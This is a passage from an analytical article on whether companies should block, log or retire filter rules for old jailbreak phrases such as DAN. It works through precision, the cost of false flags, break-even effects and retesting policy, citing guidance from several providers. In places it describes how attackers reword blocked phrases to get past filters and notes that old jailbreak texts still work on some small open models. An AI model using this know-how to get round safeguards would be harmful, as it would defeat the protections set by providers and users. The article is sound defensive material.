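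Researchers could directly count how often people use these phrases in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of about a million real chatbot conversations each. Both had appeared by 2024, so the count would cover the phrases' early years and could be far from today's rate. Use may have fallen as the phrases stopped working, or people may still paste them out of curiosity.

A company can estimate the current rate from its own logs by running the rule and having people check how many of a random sample of matches are real jailbreak texts. To estimate how many attempts the rule missed, it would also need to check a random sample of unmatched prompts. If jailbreaks are rare, that second sample has to be large. By the rule of three, finding no jailbreaks in 3,000 unmatched prompts would still be consistent with a rate of one in 1,000.

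## What a null result would change in a detection rule

A detection rule for old jailbreak phrases can prevent harmful answers by blocking the prompts, and it can flag people who are trying to get such answers. A null result matters mainly for prevention. If a phrase doesn't make the model more compliant, blocking it prevents very few harmful answers. But someone who pastes a DAN text around a request for malware has shown an interest in malware, whether or not the model answers.

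Failed attempts already matter to providers. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists two medium-severity security alerts, one for jailbreak attempts that its Prompt Shields detector blocked and another for attempts it detected but let through. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to get around safety systems separately from harmful content, which suggests an unsuccessful attempt can also lead to a warning.

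### What blocking gains and costs

In this invented example, a company receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 500 are real attempts using old phrases. Its rule catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other prompts:

- correct flags: 500 × 0.9 = 450
- false flags: 999,500 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- share of flags that are correct (precision): 450 ÷ 1,450 = 31%

Suppose a test shows that the phrases raise compliance by at most 0.5 percentage points. Blocking the 450 attempts then prevents at most 450 × 0.005 = 2.25 extra harmful answers, but also blocks about 1,000 innocent prompts. The benefit is probably even smaller, because a blocked user can reword the prompt and try again.

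Blocking also stops harmful answers the model would have given without the phrase. If the model complies with 1% of the plain requests, blocking stops another four or five answers. But the user can get those answers by deleting the phrase and asking again, so a phrase rule is a poor defence against them.

The balance changes quickly if the phrase has a larger effect:

| Compliance added by the phrase | Extra harmful answers prevented | Innocent prompts blocked for each one |
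|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | about 2 | about 440 |
| 5 points | about 23 | about 44 |
| 50 points | 225 | about 4 |

Whether 440 blocked prompts are too many depends on how bad the harmful answer would be. If the company can say how many wrongly blocked prompts would be as bad as one harmful answer (the cost ratio), it can calculate the effect at which blocking breaks even:

break-even effect = false flags ÷ (correct flags × cost ratio).

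With a cost ratio of 100, the break-even effect is 1,000 ÷ (450 × 100), or 2.2 points. A phrase that adds at most 0.5 points is below that, so blocking it isn't worthwhile. With a ratio of 1,000, the break-even effect is 0.22 points, so a test that rules out effects above 0.5 points can't show whether blocking is worthwhile.

The break-even effect is therefore a sensible equivalence margin for this decision. A company whose chatbot could help someone build a weapon needs a much smaller margin, and a much larger test, than one whose chatbot books holidays.

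### What a flag is worth in an account review

The same 1,450 flags are useful because a flagged prompt in the example has a 31% chance of being a real attempt, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a randomly chosen prompt. A 31% chance is still far too low to justify suspending anyone, since about two out of three flagged prompts are innocent.

A second signal can reduce the number of false flags. Suppose a classifier that looks for harmful requests marks 60% of the 450 real attempts and 2% of the 1,000 false flags. Keeping only the marked prompts leaves 270 real attempts and 20 innocent prompts, so 93% of the remaining cases are real attempts. The other 180 real attempts drop out of the review.

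Microsoft uses several signals in this way when it monitors its Azure OpenAI service for abuse. It scores how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and the model's replies and how severe that content is, and it treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. If an automated or human review then confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

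A user's flag count can mislead if one harmless habit produces every flag. A novelist writing about a chatbot called DAN may trigger the rule every day for a month, so a score based only on that count would pick out the most active innocent users. The content of the requests would probably distinguish the novelist from someone who keeps asking for malware.

A company may have to build this account history itself. Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and replies, checks each one separately and doesn't track the conversation, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

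### The case for retiring the rule

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. He was writing about prompt injection, but his argument applies at least as well to jailbreaks, where the attacker usually sees the refusal and can immediately try something else.

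A null result adds to this argument. Attackers who reword the phrase get past the rule, and those who copy it unchanged gain almost nothing from it, so blocking affects innocent users most. The rule can also create a false sense of security. In the example, a monthly report could list 1,450 blocked attacks when the rule had prevented about two harmful answers.

This is a good argument against blocking, but the rule can also provide early warning of an attack. David C also advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Someone who begins with DAN may later try a method that succeeds. The value of the warning depends on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

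### The case for continuing to block

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends filtering out known injection patterns before they reach Claude, as one layer of defense alongside a small screening model, a careful system prompt and action against repeat offenders. A defender of phrase rules could add that matching text takes almost no compute, and that an existing rule would help if a model update made an old phrase effective again.

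In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes, however, that recorded incidents are relatively few. The ranking also covers a whole class of attacks, so it only weakly supports blocking a few texts from 2023.

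Layers of defense are most useful when one catches what another misses. In the example, the 500 attempts would produce at most 2.5 extra harmful answers without the rule and at most 0.25 with it. This is a tenfold reduction, but of a small number. The rule takes few resources to run, but it also blocks prompts from 1,000 people.

The argument is much stronger when several models share one gateway, a service that receives prompts and passes them to different models. A company might use a current commercial model for most work and a small open model from 2024, fine-tuned on its own documents, for the rest. A null result on the commercial model is no reason to expect one on the open model, since some of the 2023 texts still work on small open models. Microsoft has not evaluated the open models and other outside models it offers, and it tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whichever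 model they choose.

Suppose 10% of the prompts in the example go to the older model, on which the phrases add 40 points of compliance:

| Model | Attempts caught | Extra harmful answers prevented | Innocent prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 45 | 18 | about 100 |
| Current model | 405 | about 2 | about 900 |

Blocking only on the older model would still prevent 18 of the 20 answers and would cut the number of wrongly blocked prompts by nine tenths. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that customers on its platform can attach a different filter to each deployed model. A mixed gateway is therefore a good reason to keep blocking for the models that need it, but it justifies a single rule for every model only if the company can't tell which model will receive a prompt.

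### From blocking to logging

A company can also keep the rule but stop it from blocking anything. For false alarms in Prompt Shields, Microsoft suggests switching from "block" to "annotate", which records the detection and lets the prompt through. Amazon Web Services has a similar option for individual words, described in *GuardrailWordConfig*.

Providers often recommend this setting as a trial period. Google Cloud advises customers to inspect prompts without blocking them at first, study the logs, and then turn on blocking. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* presents detect mode as a way to find false alarms before deployment. If a phrase no longer affects the model, its rule can stay in this setting.

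Letting the prompts through could add up to two harmful answers per million prompts. A filter on the model's replies could catch some of these, and it would also apply to harmful answers unrelated to the old phrases.

Reading 1,450 flagged prompts at two minutes each would take about 48 hours. The second classifier in the example would cut this to under ten hours. A company that has neither the staff nor the software to follow up on the flags should retire the rule, because it would otherwise be logging people's conversations for no purpose.

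Reading the logs also raises a privacy problem, because about two thirds of the flagged prompts would come from innocent users. Some customers won't allow a provider's staff to read their prompts. Microsoft lets eligible customers with confidential data apply to opt out of human review, but warns that its detection of abuse may then be less accurate. A provider could reduce the intrusion by recording only the account, the time and the name of the rule, and keeping the text briefly or not at all. But without the text, reviewers will find it harder to recognise the novelist.

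Logging seems the best default for a model with a null result, as long as someone will use the logs and a single flag never leads to a penalty by itself.

### If the phrase still has an effect

A test may instead show that the phrase makes the model refuse more often. If it raises refusals of harmless requests by 20 percentage points, and the model would otherwise answer all of the 1,000 innocent prompts, turning off the block would let about 800 of them get an answer. The model itself would refuse the other 200. Only further training is likely to solve that problem fully, but the product could suggest that those users remove the quoted text and ask again.

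Blocking an old jailbreak phrase can help an attacker. The old texts made attacks on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 less likely to succeed, so if a block had led users to drop them, their attacks would have succeeded more often.

If the phrase still lowers refusals of harmful requests, blocking is easier to justify. If it lowers them by 50 points, the rule in the example could prevent up to 225 harmful answers, while blocking about four innocent prompts for each one prevented. It would actually prevent fewer because some users would reword the text, so the rule is best as a stopgap until the company can retrain or replace the model.

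If the interval for the phrase effect includes both zero and the break-even effect, the test is inconclusive, and the company should leave the rule unchanged and run a larger test.

### When the tested system already has a filter

A tester who works through a commercial product may be testing the very filter that the company is thinking of removing. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests with a control text and 21% with the old phrase, but a filter blocks 90% of the prompts that contain the phrase. The tester will see

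compliance with the phrase = 10% × 21% = 2.1%.

The phrase appears to add only 1.1 points. In a large enough test, this would be a null result at a 2-point margin. If the company then removed the filter because the phrase "no longer works", the effect would rise to 20 points.

With harmless requests, the same filter can lead to the opposite mistake. If it blocks 90% of sums that contain the phrase, the tester will see a refusal rate of at least 90% and may conclude that the model overreacts to old jailbreak texts, even if the model would have answered every sum.

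It can be hard to remove every filter before a test. Customers can turn off Microsoft's jailbreak detector, which is on by default, but they need approval to turn off its filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Some filters also leave no visible sign. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a classifier that suspects misuse can add instructions to Claude's system prompt during a conversation. If Claude then refuses, the classifier helped cause the refusal even though Claude wrote it.

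Filters can also affect the detector. Anthropic suggests screening prompts with a small Claude model, but warns that this model's own safety classifiers may decline the screening request. It advises developers to treat such a refusal as a verdict that the prompt is harmful. This is cautious for a product, but a tester should count these cases separately because the screening model never gave a verdict.

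The right test depends on the decision it will inform. A company that is considering removing one filter should test with that filter off and everything that will remain on. The result will show what users would experience after the change, but not whether the model or another filter is responsible. If the remaining filters belong to the provider, the result holds only until the provider changes them.

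Microsoft returns two values for each prompt, one for whether Prompt Shields detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the prompt. In annotate mode, the model still replies to prompts that the filter would have blocked, so testers can use one set of prompts to measure both how many old jailbreak texts the filter detects and how often those texts get a harmful answer.

A company that always blocks the phrase can't learn from ordinary use whether it still changes the model's behavior, because the company's logs contain no replies to the blocked prompts. The rule may have become unnecessary years ago without anyone being able to tell.

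### When to test again

Because a null result holds only for the conditions of the test, a company needs to decide which changes call for a new one. Providers' advice on this is fairly general. Microsoft tells customers to repeat their measurements after adding a filter, and Google Cloud recommends testing on known good and bad examples and then monitoring continuously. For old jailbreak phrases, a more specific policy could look like this:

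| Change | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or further training | The model may refuse different requests | Test harmful and harmless requests |
| New system prompt, reasoning setting or position for the user's text | The same phrase can fail in one place and work in another | Test harmful and harmless requests |
| Filter removed or loosened | The filter may have produced the null result | Test harmful requests |
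| Filter added or tightened | It may block innocent prompts | Test harmless requests |
| Model given access to tools or private data | Compliance could do more damage | Recalculate the break-even effect |
| More flags than usual, or a new version of an old text | Users may have found something that works | Read the replies and test the new text |

The change to tools is easy to overlook because the model may refuse as often as before. David C warns that an attacker who controls a model with tools could do whatever direct access to those tools would allow. That raises the cost ratio and lowers the break-even effect, so the old test may no longer be precise enough.

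Most of these checks can start small. If a model complies with none of 600 harmful requests that include the phrase, its compliance rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The phrase can't be adding more than that total, so this first test needs no control text. If the model does comply a few times, a full test with a control is needed, because it might have complied without the phrase.

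Vendors don't announce every model change, so a company that uses a commercial model also needs a regular test, perhaps once a month. Logging can reveal a large change sooner. If an update suddenly gave the phrases an effect of 50 points, about 225 of the 1,450 flagged prompts in the example would receive harmful answers because of the phrase. Reading 20 flagged conversations at random would give a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the effect were 5 points, it would take about 190 conversations to have a 95% chance.

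If a quick test or the logs show harmful answers, the company can set the rule back to blocking for that model while it runs the full test, because a few weeks of wrongly blocked prompts are usually easier to correct than harmful answers over the same period.
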